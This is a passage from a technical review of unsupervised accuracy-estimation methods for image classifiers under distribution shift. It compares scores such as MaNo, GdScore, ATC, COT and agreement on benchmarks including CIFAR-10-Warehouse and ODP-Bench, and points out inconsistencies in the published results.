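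The subpopulation results have the same weakness, because Xie and colleagues built those test sets from ImageNet-C too. New subgroups lower accuracy, but if they lower it by a similar amount at every severity, the points still lie on a line. This would explain how R squared can reach 0.98 on BREEDS, where Garg and colleagues found that even the best estimator was off by more than 10 percentage points.

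Natural shifts separate the scores much more clearly than corruptions do. No score keeps an average R squared of 0.9, and MDE drops from 0.95 on corruptions to 0.27, with only 0.05 on PACS. COT comes close to MaNo, although Xie and colleagues describe MaNo as clearly ahead. Rotation prediction is among the weaker scores on corruptions but third by R squared on natural shifts, and on OfficeHome its average rho of 0.944 is higher than MaNo's 0.913. It may hold up better because it doesn't use the classifier's confidence, which can be too high on an unfamiliar style.

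### Why the natural-shift results are harder to interpret

The natural-shift results probably do not come from one fixed model. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), a related paper by several of the same researchers, has the same OfficeHome figures for the older methods. In that paper, they trained one network on each of the four styles and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 pairs of network and test set. Nearly all the rho values for PACS and OfficeHome are ones that rho can take with exactly 12 points, so each correlation seems to combine four networks with three test sets each.

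A score could therefore follow accuracy well for each network and still do badly over all 12 points, for example if the network trained on sketches were much more confident than the one trained on photos. The low correlations may partly reflect such differences between networks, not only the difficulty of natural shifts. If a score were unrelated to accuracy, its rho over 12 independent points would have a standard error of 0.30, and these points are not independent. The gap between MaNo's average rho of 0.94 and COT's 0.87 is therefore weak evidence that MaNo is better.

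The absolute values of rho also hide some reversals. A few of the averages that Xie and colleagues give don't make sense unless some of the values are negative. For MDE on PACS, they report 0.153, 0.104 and 0.244 for the three networks and an average of 0.065, which is lower than all three. The average is right if the first value has the opposite sign to the others:

(−0.153 + 0.104 + 0.244)/3 = 0.065.

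For the Fréchet distance on PACS, the three values are 0.804, 0.622 and 0.832, but the reported average is 0.337, which would fit if the ResNet50 value had the opposite sign to the other two. In that case, ResNet50 tended to be more accurate on test sets further from the source data, and a developer who labelled the most distant sets first would have started with the easy ones. The table above uses the unsigned values, so it overstates how well these scores follow accuracy.

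MaNo uses a threshold of 5 to choose between softmax and the polynomial, and its result on PACS depends on that value. Xie and colleagues tried six thresholds with ResNet18.

| Threshold | CIFAR-10-C | OfficeHome | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 3 | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.827 |
| 7 or 9 | 0.995 | 0.777 | 0.827 |

*R squared of MaNo with ResNet18.*

Only a threshold of 5 works on both natural data sets. Xie and colleagues support it with a probabilistic argument but acknowledge that the rule is partly heuristic and that the best threshold may depend on the data and the number of classes. A developer with a new data set would need labels to check the choice. With a threshold of 3, MaNo's R squared on PACS would be well below the 0.790 that COT reaches with the same network. The threshold makes no difference on CIFAR-10-C, so tests on corruptions alone would not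 have revealed the problem.

The polynomial seems to matter more than the rest of MaNo's formula. When Xie and colleagues added MaNo's choice between softmax and the polynomial to the nuclear norm, the nuclear norm's R squared on PACS rose from 0.609 to 0.851, slightly above MaNo's. The same change lowered mean confidence's R squared from 0.594 to 0.574.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a line from score to accuracy on 90% of the test sets and used it to predict accuracy on the rest. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the MAE was 0.4 percentage points for MaNo, 0.7 for COT and 3.3 for mean confidence. On OfficeHome, it was 1.2 for COT, 1.8 for mean confidence and 3.1 for MaNo. But OfficeHome has only 12 data points, so the held-out 10% is just one or two of them, and the errors depend heavily on which ones were held out.

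### A score based on gradients

*Leveraging Gradients* proposes another score, GdScore, which measures how strongly a training step on the target data would change the classifier. A gradient gives the direction and size of the weight changes that would reduce the training loss fastest. If the network already fits the target data, the gradient should be small.

Computing a gradient requires labels, so Xie and colleagues make up substitutes. If the classifier's confidence on an input is above 0.5, they use the predicted class as the label. Otherwise they draw a class at random. For each input, the gradient for a class's weights in the last layer is

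(predicted probability − label) × features,

where the label is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.04 for "fox". With the label "cat", the differences are −0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, so the gradient is small. For a less certain prediction of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and a random label of "fox", they are 0.45, 0.35 and −0.80. GdScore averages the gradients over all inputs and then measures the size of the result with a norm:

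GdScore = (Σ |g|^0.3)^(1/0.3),

where g runs over the entries of the averaged gradient. The low exponent increases the influence of small entries. Xie and colleagues chose it because larger exponents gave lower correlations in their tests.

GdScore needs one pass of the target data through the network and a gradient for the last layer only. This makes it up to 80% faster than projection norm, which trains a whole network. Gradients from earlier layers did not improve the score's correlation with accuracy, and training for more than one epoch lowered it.

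GdScore follows accuracy closely on corruptions, with an average R squared of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on ImageNet. It reaches 0.84 on OfficeHome but only 0.61 on Office-31, a set of 31 kinds of office object in three styles, where the dispersion score reaches 0.62. Xie and colleagues describe GdScore as the best method overall, but their main table leaves out COT, MDE and the nuclear norm. The MaNo paper reports the same figures for the older methods on the shared data sets, which suggests the two sets of results are comparable. The nuclear norm has a higher R squared than GdScore on the CIFAR-10 corruptions (0.99) and on Entity-13 (0.99 against 0.97), but a lower one on OfficeHome (0.73). MaNo is at least slightly ahead of GdScore on all three data sets and doesn't compute a gradient.

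The confidence threshold, set to 0.5, also hardly matters on corruptions but has a large effect on natural shifts. With ResNet18, R squared on CIFAR-10-C stays between 0.959 and 0.972 for thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On Office-31, it is 0.495 with a threshold of 0, peaks at 0.685 with 0.4 and falls to 0.114 with 0.8. Some of this variation may be noise, because Office-31's three styles give only six pairs of network and test set. But a developer who tuned the threshold on corrupted images would have no reason to avoid 0.8.

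### CIFAR-10-Warehouse

A fairer test of natural shift would apply the same network to many real test sets. In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2024) collected 180 sets, each containing all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The sets total 608,691 images, usually with between 300 and 8,000 per set.

Sun and colleagues gathered 143 of the sets from Google, Bing, Baidu, 360, Sogou, Flickr and Pexels. For 95 of these, they searched for each class name with a colour filter, such as yellow dogs on Google, and made each combination of site and colour a test set. For the other 48, they added "cartoon" to searches on four of the sites. They made the remaining 37 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text. Twelve of these contain ordinary pictures in different colours, 12 contain cartoons, and 13 show the objects in odd forms or places, such as in origami, as Lego models or painted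 on a T-shirt. They removed wrong images by hand and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues used 188 corrupted sets based on CIFAR-10 and its two replications, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. They tested most of the familiar scores, along with bag-of-prototypes and MS-AoL. Bag-of-prototypes groups the network's features around typical examples and compares how the source and target inputs are distributed over these groups. MS-AoL adapts Baek and colleagues' agreement method to one model on many test sets. It takes a lot of computation, because Sun and colleagues use 70 networks, which form 2,415 pairs for every test set.

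A regression line fitted on 179 of the sets converted each score to a predicted accuracy, as a percentage, on the one left out. The ATC and DoC scores were converted this way too, although both methods can estimate accuracy without labelled target sets. The errors are therefore not comparable with those in the previous section, where the methods had no labelled target sets.

| Score | Corruptions | Warehouse: photos | Warehouse: generated | Warehouse: cartoons | Warehouse: all 180 |
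|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AoL | 3.32 | 2.72 | 7.17 | 5.78 | 4.45 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.58 | 4.82 | 5.00 | 7.15 | 5.48 |
| Bag-of-prototypes | 3.63 | 5.24 | 7.68 | 6.78 | 6.15 |
| Share of inputs with confidence above 0.9 | 3.59 | 4.34 | 7.70 | 9.53 | 6.42 |
| ATC-MC | 3.74 | 4.57 | 7.74 | 9.88 | 6.64 |
| DoC | 3.81 | 4.63 | 7.86 | 10.10 | 6.75 |
| Entropy | 3.97 | 4.73 | 7.89 | 10.28 | 6.86 |
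| Fréchet distance | 6.04 | 6.24 | 7.43 | 9.48 | 7.35 |

*MAE in percentage points, averaged over 40 networks. "Cartoons" are those from web searches.*

The average error over all methods rises from 3.96 points on corruptions to 6.40 on the Warehouse sets. Most of the increase comes from cartoons and generated images. The ordinary photos are only a little harder than the corruptions, and MS-AoL does better on them, so natural shifts are not always much harder than synthetic ones. How far the images are from the training data seems to matter more than whether they come from a camera or a program.

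Sun and colleagues stress that the methods rank differently on the corruptions and the Warehouse sets. For three networks examined separately, the rank correlation between the methods' errors on the two collections was 0.07 for ResNet44, and 0.73 and 0.64 for the others. For ResNet44, the share of inputs with confidence above 0.9 ranked first of the ten methods on the corruptions but fourth on the Warehouse sets, while MS-AoL rose from eighth to first. However, nine of the ten methods were within a point of each other on the corruptions, so small differences determined most of the ranking there.

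When results are averaged over 40 networks, however, the methods rank in the same order in both collections, except that bag-of-prototypes and the share of confident inputs swap third and fourth place (rank correlation 0.99). Corruptions are therefore a good guide to which methods work best on average across these sets, but a poor guide to how large the errors will be. They can also be a poor guide for any one network, which is usually what a developer cares about.

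The best method also varies within the Warehouse collection. On the generated images, the nuclear norm is ahead of MS-AoL by more than two points. But the nuclear norm became less reliable when Sun and colleagues removed one or two classes from the test sets. Confidence-based scores were more stable, and they improved when deer and horses, which networks easily confuse, were removed.

Whether an error of 6 or 7 points is good depends on how much the accuracies vary. For networks that Sun and colleagues trained in a separate experiment, most accuracies on the 180 sets were between 60% and 90%. If the CIFAR-10 networks have a similar spread, always predicting the average accuracy would give an error of around 7 or 8 points. The Fréchet distance, with an error of 7.35, would then be about as accurate as predicting the average. This rough comparison suggests that several of the scores are of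 limited use for predicting accuracy as a percentage on these images.

The test conditions also favour the methods. When Sun and colleagues leave out the red images from Google, the 179 sets used to fit the line still include Google images in other colours. A developer facing a new kind of image would rarely have so many similar labelled sets. Leaving out a whole search engine, or all the cartoons, would be a harder test of whether the line holds for new kinds of images.

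Image size also matters. When Sun and colleagues used 224-pixel images and networks trained on another data set with the same classes, most correlations rose, and scores based on confidence tended to do better than those based on features. So part of the difficulty at 32 pixels may come from the loss of detail rather than the variety of the images. Reducing the test sets towards 100 images had a smaller effect, but it made all the methods less accurate, especially on the Warehouse sets.

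### Combining several scores

Combining scores might help if they fail on different shifts. A competition at a workshop of the 2023 computer vision conference CVPR provided a test. In *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data*, the winners, Chen, Zhang and Song, trained a small network to predict whether a classifier is right on each image and averaged these predictions to estimate the classifier's accuracy.

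The small network has six inputs. Three are familiar: the entropy of the class probabilities, whether the confidence is above ATC's threshold, and the Fréchet distance, which is the same for all images in a set. The other three describe the image. Two measure how much its pixels vary, and the third measures sharpness from how strongly brightness changes at edges. These image features could reveal that an image is blurred even when the classifier is still confident.

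Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 transformed versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, made with Deng and Zheng's procedure. They then compared it with other methods on 40 validation sets made up of CIFAR-10.1, corrupted versions of it, and photographs from Flickr. The comparison tests whether what the network learned from transformed images carries over to other shifts. They report root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight than MAE does and is never smaller than MAE.

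Regressions on a single score had RMSEs between 5.0 and 7.8 points for ResNet-56 and between 6.0 and 13.4 for RepVGG-A0, another image classifier. The Fréchet distance had the lowest error for both classifiers, although it has the highest in the Warehouse comparison. Rotation prediction had the highest error for RepVGG-A0. The next table gives the small network's errors as Chen and colleagues added inputs.

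| Inputs | ResNet-56 | RepVGG-A0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6.11 | 7.82 |
| Entropy and ATC | 6.11 | 7.83 |
| Entropy, ATC and Fréchet distance | 2.92 | 5.78 |
| All six, including image features | 3.16 | 3.65 |

*RMSE in percentage points on the 40 validation sets.*

Combining scores helps when they draw on different information, though the gain depends on the classifier. Adding ATC to entropy doesn't help, as expected, because both are calculated from the same class probabilities. Adding the Fréchet distance helps a lot because it uses the network's features instead. Adding the image features reduces the error by about two points for RepVGG-A0 but slightly increases it for ResNet-56.

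On the competition's other 100 test sets, which entrants could not inspect, the network with all six inputs had an RMSE of 6.69 points. Chen and colleagues reduced it to 6.40 by adjusting the training loss for sets with very low accuracy, and to 6.37 by averaging two versions of the network. This won the competition, but the error was still nearly twice that on the validation sets. The hidden sets may have been harder, or Chen and colleagues may have chosen a design that happened to suit the validation sets. The training data may also be a cause, because all 1,000 training sets are altered copies of the same 10,000 photographs. Generating more of them would add new distortions but no new objects or scenes.

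## Many models on one test set: which methods rank them correctly

A developer may want to know which of dozens of trained classifiers available for download will do best on one target set. To rank them, a score has to reflect differences between the models, such as how well each one copes with noisy images. A score that only measures how noisy the images are is of little help, because every model gets the same images.

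### ODP-Bench and its results by kind of shift

Yu and colleagues built ODP-Bench for this task. For the ImageNet variants, they took 109 networks from Torchvision, a public library of pretrained image models. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 19 and 36 architectures with three random seeds each. The WILDS pools use 30 architectures that start from ImageNet weights. For data sets with several styles or settings, such as PACS and NICO++, they held out one style or group of settings at a time, trained 30 models on the rest, and averaged rho over the held-out parts. (The printed pool sizes add up to 1,453 models instead of the stated 1,444, probably because the 39 listed for Amazon should be 30.)

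They ran ten methods on these pools, excluding methods that require further training, such as rotation prediction, self-training ensembles and projection norm. The table groups their 29 target sets by kind of shift. "New collections" are CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet-V2, STL-10, CINIC-10 (which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10) and VLCS (which covers five classes in four older photo collections). "Other photos" are NICO++, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet (objects from unusual angles) and ImageNet-Vid (video frames). "Field data" are the six WILDS sets and TerraInc (wildlife photos from cameras in different places).

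| Method | Corruptions (4) | New collections (6) | Styles (5) | Other photos (4) | Field data (7) | Worst subgroups (3) | Sets with rho above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20 |
| ATC | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 19 |
| COTT | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 18 |
| NI | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.32 | 15 of 27 |
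| Nuclear norm | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 7 |
| Dispersion score | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 7 |
| COT | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.89 | 7 |
| DoC | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.23 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 5 |
| MDE, sign reversed | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 5 |
| MaNo | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.29 | −0.06 | |

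*Average rho over the target sets in each group, calculated from the results for each set. The number of sets is in brackets. NI has no results on the two text data sets.*

Agreement, ATC, COTT and NI are clearly ahead of the other six methods. Agreement is best or tied for best on 12 of the 29 sets. The three worst-subgroup sets lower COTT's overall average, but on the other 26 it has the highest average rho (0.76, compared with 0.74 for agreement and 0.73 for ATC). Yu and colleagues point out that the four leading methods use different information (confidence, class proportions, other models and altered inputs), so the results don't favour one approach.

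The table reverses the sign of MDE because the score should probably fall as accuracy rises. Peng and colleagues derive a link between MDE and the classification loss, which is usually lower for more accurate classifiers. They report positive correlations between MDE and accuracy, but their pseudo-code defines accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If they used that definition in the experiments, the positive correlations mean that MDE falls as actual accuracy rises, which would agree with the negative rho on most ODP-Bench sets.

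The sign affects the averages that Yu and colleagues use to order the data sets by difficulty. As printed, the mean rho over the ten methods is 0.746 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.435 on FMoW, 0.185 on Camelyon17, 0.059 on Waterbirds and −0.248 on CheXpert. With MDE reversed, the means are 0.91, 0.57, 0.12, 0.05 and −0.36. The order of these five sets stays the same, but the gap between the easy and hard ones grows. (Another slip affects the printed counts of effective methods. They are given as three for both Amazon and CivilComments, but only ATC and agreement have a rho above 0.7 there.)

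For the best methods, average rho falls only modestly between corruptions and changes of style, from 0.91 to 0.81 for agreement, 0.91 to 0.86 for COTT and 0.86 to 0.83 for ATC. The large drops come with field data and worst subgroups. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that current methods do well on corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts is therefore too simple for these methods. Corruptions are not always easy, either. The printed mean is 0.576 on ImageNet-C and 0.473 on TinyImageNet-C, both below the 0.633 on OfficeHome, a natural shift. However, Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity for the two ImageNet sets, to save computation, while the size they list for CIFAR-10-C matches all five severities. The difference between the CIFAR and ImageNet corruptions may thus come from severity as much as from the data.

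### Why some scores cannot compare models

Agreement, ATC, COTT and DoC all have a rho above 0.95 on ImageNet-V2, the close replication of ImageNet, and NI reaches 0.85. The other five methods score much lower, with 0.36 for COT, 0.32 for the dispersion score, 0.26 for the nuclear norm, 0.22 for the reversed MDE and 0.15 for MaNo.

The four leading methods all use each model's results on source data, and the five weakest don't use them to correct for differences between models. This matters because networks of similar accuracy can have very different levels of confidence. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 100%, which lowers its confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. Some of Torchvision's newer and more accurate networks were trained this way. A score based on raw probabilities would rank them too low, while ATC would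 compensate by giving each a lower threshold. Yu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but comparing COT with COTT provides some evidence for it. Both use the same matching, but COTT adds a threshold fitted on each model's source data, which raises rho from 0.36 to 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 on average over the 26 sets without worst subgroups.

The five weak scores may also measure much the same thing. On CIFAR-10.2, the nuclear norm, MaNo and the dispersion score all have a rho of 0.511, and the reversed MDE has 0.508. Their values are almost as close on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Scores with equal correlations can still rank the models differently, but four unrelated scores would be unlikely to match this closely on three data sets. Perhaps all four mostly reflect how confident each network is.

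DoC's poor results elsewhere may be due to its definition. Yu and colleagues describe it as the difference between mean confidence on target and source data, without the source accuracy that the full method adds. This difference estimates how much accuracy a model loses, rather than its accuracy on the target data. If one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 70% to 65%, DoC without source accuracy would rank the second model first because it loses less. More accurate models often have more accuracy to lose, which could explain why DoC's rho is −0.74 on RxRx1. This explanation fails if their code does add the source accuracy.

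ODP-Bench doesn't include a baseline that ranks the models by source accuracy alone. It therefore doesn't show how much ATC, COTT and agreement improve on that ranking, even on ImageNet-V2, where each has a rho of about 0.99.

### Agreement and the line it depends on

ALine-S, the simpler of the agreement methods that Baek and colleagues proposed, uses one line to convert every model's source accuracy into an estimated target accuracy. If the line slopes upwards, a model with higher source accuracy always gets a higher estimate, so ALine-S ranks models exactly as source accuracy does. Only ALine-D, which also uses each model's agreement with the others on target data, can change the order. Yu and colleagues don't say which version they ran, so their agreement results may only show how well source accuracy ranks the models.

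Baek and colleagues tested both versions on pools of 50 models for ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 for most other shifts. They measured the error in percentage points and averaged it over the models. For ATC and DoC, they used the better of the results with and without temperature scaling. The table also gives the rho of agreement in ODP-Bench, which used different models.

| Target set | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | GDE | Rho of agreement in ODP-Bench |
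|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 | 0.807 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 | 0.859 |
| RxRx1 | high, no figure given | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 | 0.979 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 | −0.637 |

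*The columns from ALine-D to GDE are MAE in percentage points.*

ALine-D has the lowest error on 7 of the 10 shifts that Baek and colleagues tested, three of which are CIFAR-10 corruptions that the table leaves out. Its lead over ATC is usually a few tenths of a point, but it is much larger on RxRx1, iWildCam and Camelyon17. This is partly because ATC becomes inaccurate for models with low target accuracy, while ALine-D is about equally accurate for weak and strong models. That consistency is useful for comparing models, because an estimator that is wrong mainly about weak ones can rank them too high. Baek and colleagues also say that ALine-D beats earlier methods where the line fits badly, but average confidence has a slightly lower error on iWildCam (4.46 points).

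The last column supports the method's reliability check. The method's rho in ODP-Bench is at least 0.8 where agreement closely follows a line, but only 0.51 on iWildCam and −0.64 on Camelyon17, where the line fits badly. Seven data sets are too few to set a cut-off for R², but no other method in ODP-Bench has a comparable check.

A good fit doesn't guarantee accurate percentages, however. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has an R² of 0.996, yet ALine-D is off by almost four points. This is the one shift on which Baek and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the slopes of the two lines, 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy. For a model with 95% source accuracy, which is 1.645 on the probit scale, the agreement line gives

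0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226 = 1.15, or 88%,

and the accuracy line gives

0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.98, or 84%.

The gap of four points is about the size of ALine-D's average error. It wouldn't affect the ranking, since both lines slope upwards.

Calibration seems to matter less for ranking than the theory behind GDE might suggest. Yu and colleagues found much worse calibration on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked models better on RxRx1, with a rho of 0.979 compared with 0.926. This is consistent with the theory, because ranking requires only that models with higher agreement tend to be more accurate, not that disagreement equal the error rate. Bad calibration alone is therefore not a reason to reject agreement for ranking, although two data sets with different pools of models can't establish that calibration never matters.

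### Tissue slides and cell images

Methods that work on Camelyon17 often fail on RxRx1, and vice versa, even though the datasets are similar in two ways. Both contain microscope images, and both take their target images from a new source, which is a different hospital in Camelyon17 and a different experimental batch in RxRx1.

| Method | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|
| COT | 0.796 | 0.885 |
| Dispersion score | 0.747 | 0.863 |
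| COTT | 0.668 | 0.979 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.632 | 0.882 |
| ATC | 0.296 | 0.983 |
| MaNo | 0.056 | −0.356 |
| DoC | −0.506 | −0.738 |
| NI | −0.513 | −0.538 |
| Agreement | −0.637 | 0.979 |

*Rho in ODP-Bench.*

Much of the difference is probably due to how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that it does so very well on RxRx1 but badly on Camelyon17, where models with equal accuracy on the source hospitals can have very different accuracy at the new one. Methods that start from source results therefore have a much better basis for ranking models on RxRx1 than on Camelyon17.

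A rho of −0.637 means that agreement tended to rank the worse models higher. This could happen if the failing models all fail in the same way. Suppose half the patches contain a tumour, and two failing networks each label 95% of patches normal. They are right only about half the time but agree on at least 90% of patches. Two better networks with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes agree on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. NI could fail for a similar reason, because a network that labels almost every patch normal will usually give the same label after the patch is altered. COT would detect the problem, because it assumes that about half the patches contain a tumour. Yu and colleagues don't report what the networks predicted, so this explanation is a guess.

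A developer can't tell from a shift's name which case applies. Of the nine methods, COT is the safest choice on these two sets, since the lower of its two rhos is 0.796. The dispersion score (0.747) and COTT (0.668) are also reasonable choices.

### Easy backgrounds and hard subgroups

NICO++ is one of the easiest data sets in ODP-Bench, although its target images show objects in settings that the network hasn't seen. Nine of the ten methods have a rho above 0.7 on it, and the tenth, MDE, would too if its sign were reversed. Yu and colleagues suggest that the new backgrounds change the images but hardly change which label belongs to a given image, so the shift is mostly covariate shift. They cite earlier measurements in which NICO++ had more covariate shift, and less change in the relation between images and labels, than similar data sets. But they don't vary the two kinds of shift separately,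 so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

They hypothesize that models are overconfident on the worst subgroups. Most blond people in the CelebA training images are women, so a network can learn to treat a male face as a sign that the hair isn't blond. It then misclassifies blond men with high confidence. A score that increases with confidence would give the highest ranks to the networks that rely most on this false clue.

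Each of these target sets contains only one class, but that alone doesn't explain why the five methods that don't need a variety of classes (ATC, DoC, NI, MaNo and agreement) fail on them. Yu and colleagues tested this on PACS by computing rho separately for each of the seven categories. These subsets also contain a single class, but none has a strong false clue like the one in CelebA. The five methods' average rho was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the category, about the same as on PACS as a whole (0.72). The same methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. This fits the idea that false clues cause the failures, although PACS also differs from the subgroup data sets in many other ways.

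For COT and COTT, the problem is that the target set contains only one class, which can completely reverse the ranking. Suppose 70% of the source images are landbirds and every target image is a waterbird. A perfect, fully confident classifier labels every target image a waterbird, but COT has to assign 70% of them a landbird label, so it estimates an accuracy of 30%. A much worse classifier that labels 70% of the target images landbirds matches the source proportions. If it is fully confident, COT estimates its accuracy at 100%, but its true accuracy is 30%. This explains how COT can reach a rho of −0.96 on Waterbirds. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may be unfair to COT and COTT, but keep them to show where the methods stop working.

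DoC's rho is 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert, where the dispersion score's rho is 0.782. Neither high value is a good reason to use these methods on subgroups. Each pool has only 30 models, many of which differ only in their seed, and with ten methods and three small target sets, one or two high values could easily arise by chance.

### SoftmaxCorr and a comparison with source accuracy

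*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, an earlier study by Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), includes the missing comparison with source accuracy. It covers 573 models and 11 target sets. Its ImageNet models include 89 trained on images and text, such as CLIP.

They also propose a score, SoftmaxCorr, that rewards confident predictions spread over the classes in the right proportions. If P is the matrix of class probabilities for N inputs, they compute

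C = PᵀP/N,

which has a row and a column for each class. Confident predictions put all the weight on the diagonal, while uncertain ones put some of it elsewhere. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between C and a diagonal matrix that contains the expected class proportions. With two equally common classes, a classifier that is fully confident and predicts each class half the time gets a score of 1. If it is fully confident but always predicts the same class, it gets 0.71, and if it gives both classes a probability of 50% on every input, it also gets 0.71.

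SoftmaxCorr estimates the expected class proportions by averaging the predictions of another model, a large one related to CLIP, on the target set. Unlike COT, it can therefore account for a change in class proportions, provided that the other model's average predictions reflect the change.

| Target set | Source accuracy | ATC | Mean confidence | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.711 | 0.921 |
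| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.505 | 0.981 | 0.862 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.950 | 0.829 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.593 | 0.830 | 0.756 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.837 | 0.894 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.866 | 0.952 | 0.665 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10 with severe noise | 0.641 | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.931 |
| DomainNet | 0.350 | 0.513 | 0.403 | 0.740 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.021 | −0.111 | 0.192 | 0.420 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.598 | 0.747 | 0.637 | 0.864 |

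*Rho for the models in each pool. The average includes ObjectNet and blurred ImageNet images.*

On the close replications, ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, source accuracy ranks models nearly as well as ATC and better than SoftmaxCorr, so developers facing a shift this mild can choose the model with the best source accuracy. On sketches and artistic renditions, ATC ranks models much better than source accuracy does, partly because the pool includes models trained on images and text. Tu and colleagues found that these models don't follow the same line between source and target accuracy as ordinary ImageNet networks, so ranking by source accuracy misplaces them when both kinds are in one pool. ATC's advantage would probably be smaller in a pool of ordinary networks.

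The DomainNet models, by contrast, were trained with nine algorithms that use unlabelled target images to adapt a network to the new data. Such training can raise target accuracy without raising source accuracy, so methods that rely on source results become less informative.

Confidence-based methods fail most strikingly on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, where mean confidence has a rho of 0.05 and ATC 0.22, compared with 0.93 for SoftmaxCorr. Lu and colleagues had already found that strong corruption can make a network overpredict a few classes while remaining confident. Every class is equally common in the noisy set, so a network that predicts only a few of them must be making many mistakes, and SoftmaxCorr gives it a lower score.

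Tu and colleagues checked whether both parts of the score are necessary. On ImageNet-V2, the full score had a rho of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for a version that measures only certainty and 0.55 for one that measures only the match with the expected proportions. They also tried scoring each classifier by how often it disagreed with the outside model, which gave a rho of −0.38 on ImageNet-V2, 0.02 on ObjectNet and 0.75 on ImageNet-R. Apparently, the outside model's class proportions are useful even where its individual answers rank classifiers poorly.

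SoftmaxCorr ranks models less reliably when it has very few inputs. On CINIC-10, rho fell from 0.82 to 0.60 when Tu and colleagues used a random 1% of the images, or about 700, but 5% was enough to restore it. They also used the score to rank versions of a single network saved every ten epochs. For each of four networks trained on CIFAR-10, rho was above 0.93 on CINIC-10. This is useful for deciding when to stop training, but ranking versions of one network is easier than ranking different networks because accuracy usually changes a lot during training.

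### The same scores on both tasks

In 2025, Deng and colleagues tested 12 scores for one model on many target sets and for many models on one target set. Three of the scores are new here. Class entropy measures how evenly the average prediction is spread over the classes. Class transport distance compares the proportion of predictions in each class with equal proportions. The information maximisation score is class entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is high when predictions are confident and varied.

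For the first task, they used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CUB-200 (photos of 200 kinds of bird). They added a set of ImageNet corruptions that account for scene depth, so that fog, for instance, is thicker around distant objects. For the second task, they used 65 CIFAR-10 models and their pool of 270 ImageNet models, a third of which were trained on images and text.

| Score | One model: R² | Many models: ImageNet | Many models: CIFAR-10 | Many models: field data and DomainNet |
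|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| COT | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Class transport distance | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| ATC | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| DoC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Information maximisation | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| MaNo | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Mean confidence | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
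| Entropy | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Class entropy | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Mean energy | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

*The columns for many models give average rho. All averages are calculated from the individual results, because a few of the printed averages don't match them. The field data are Camelyon17 and iWildCam.*

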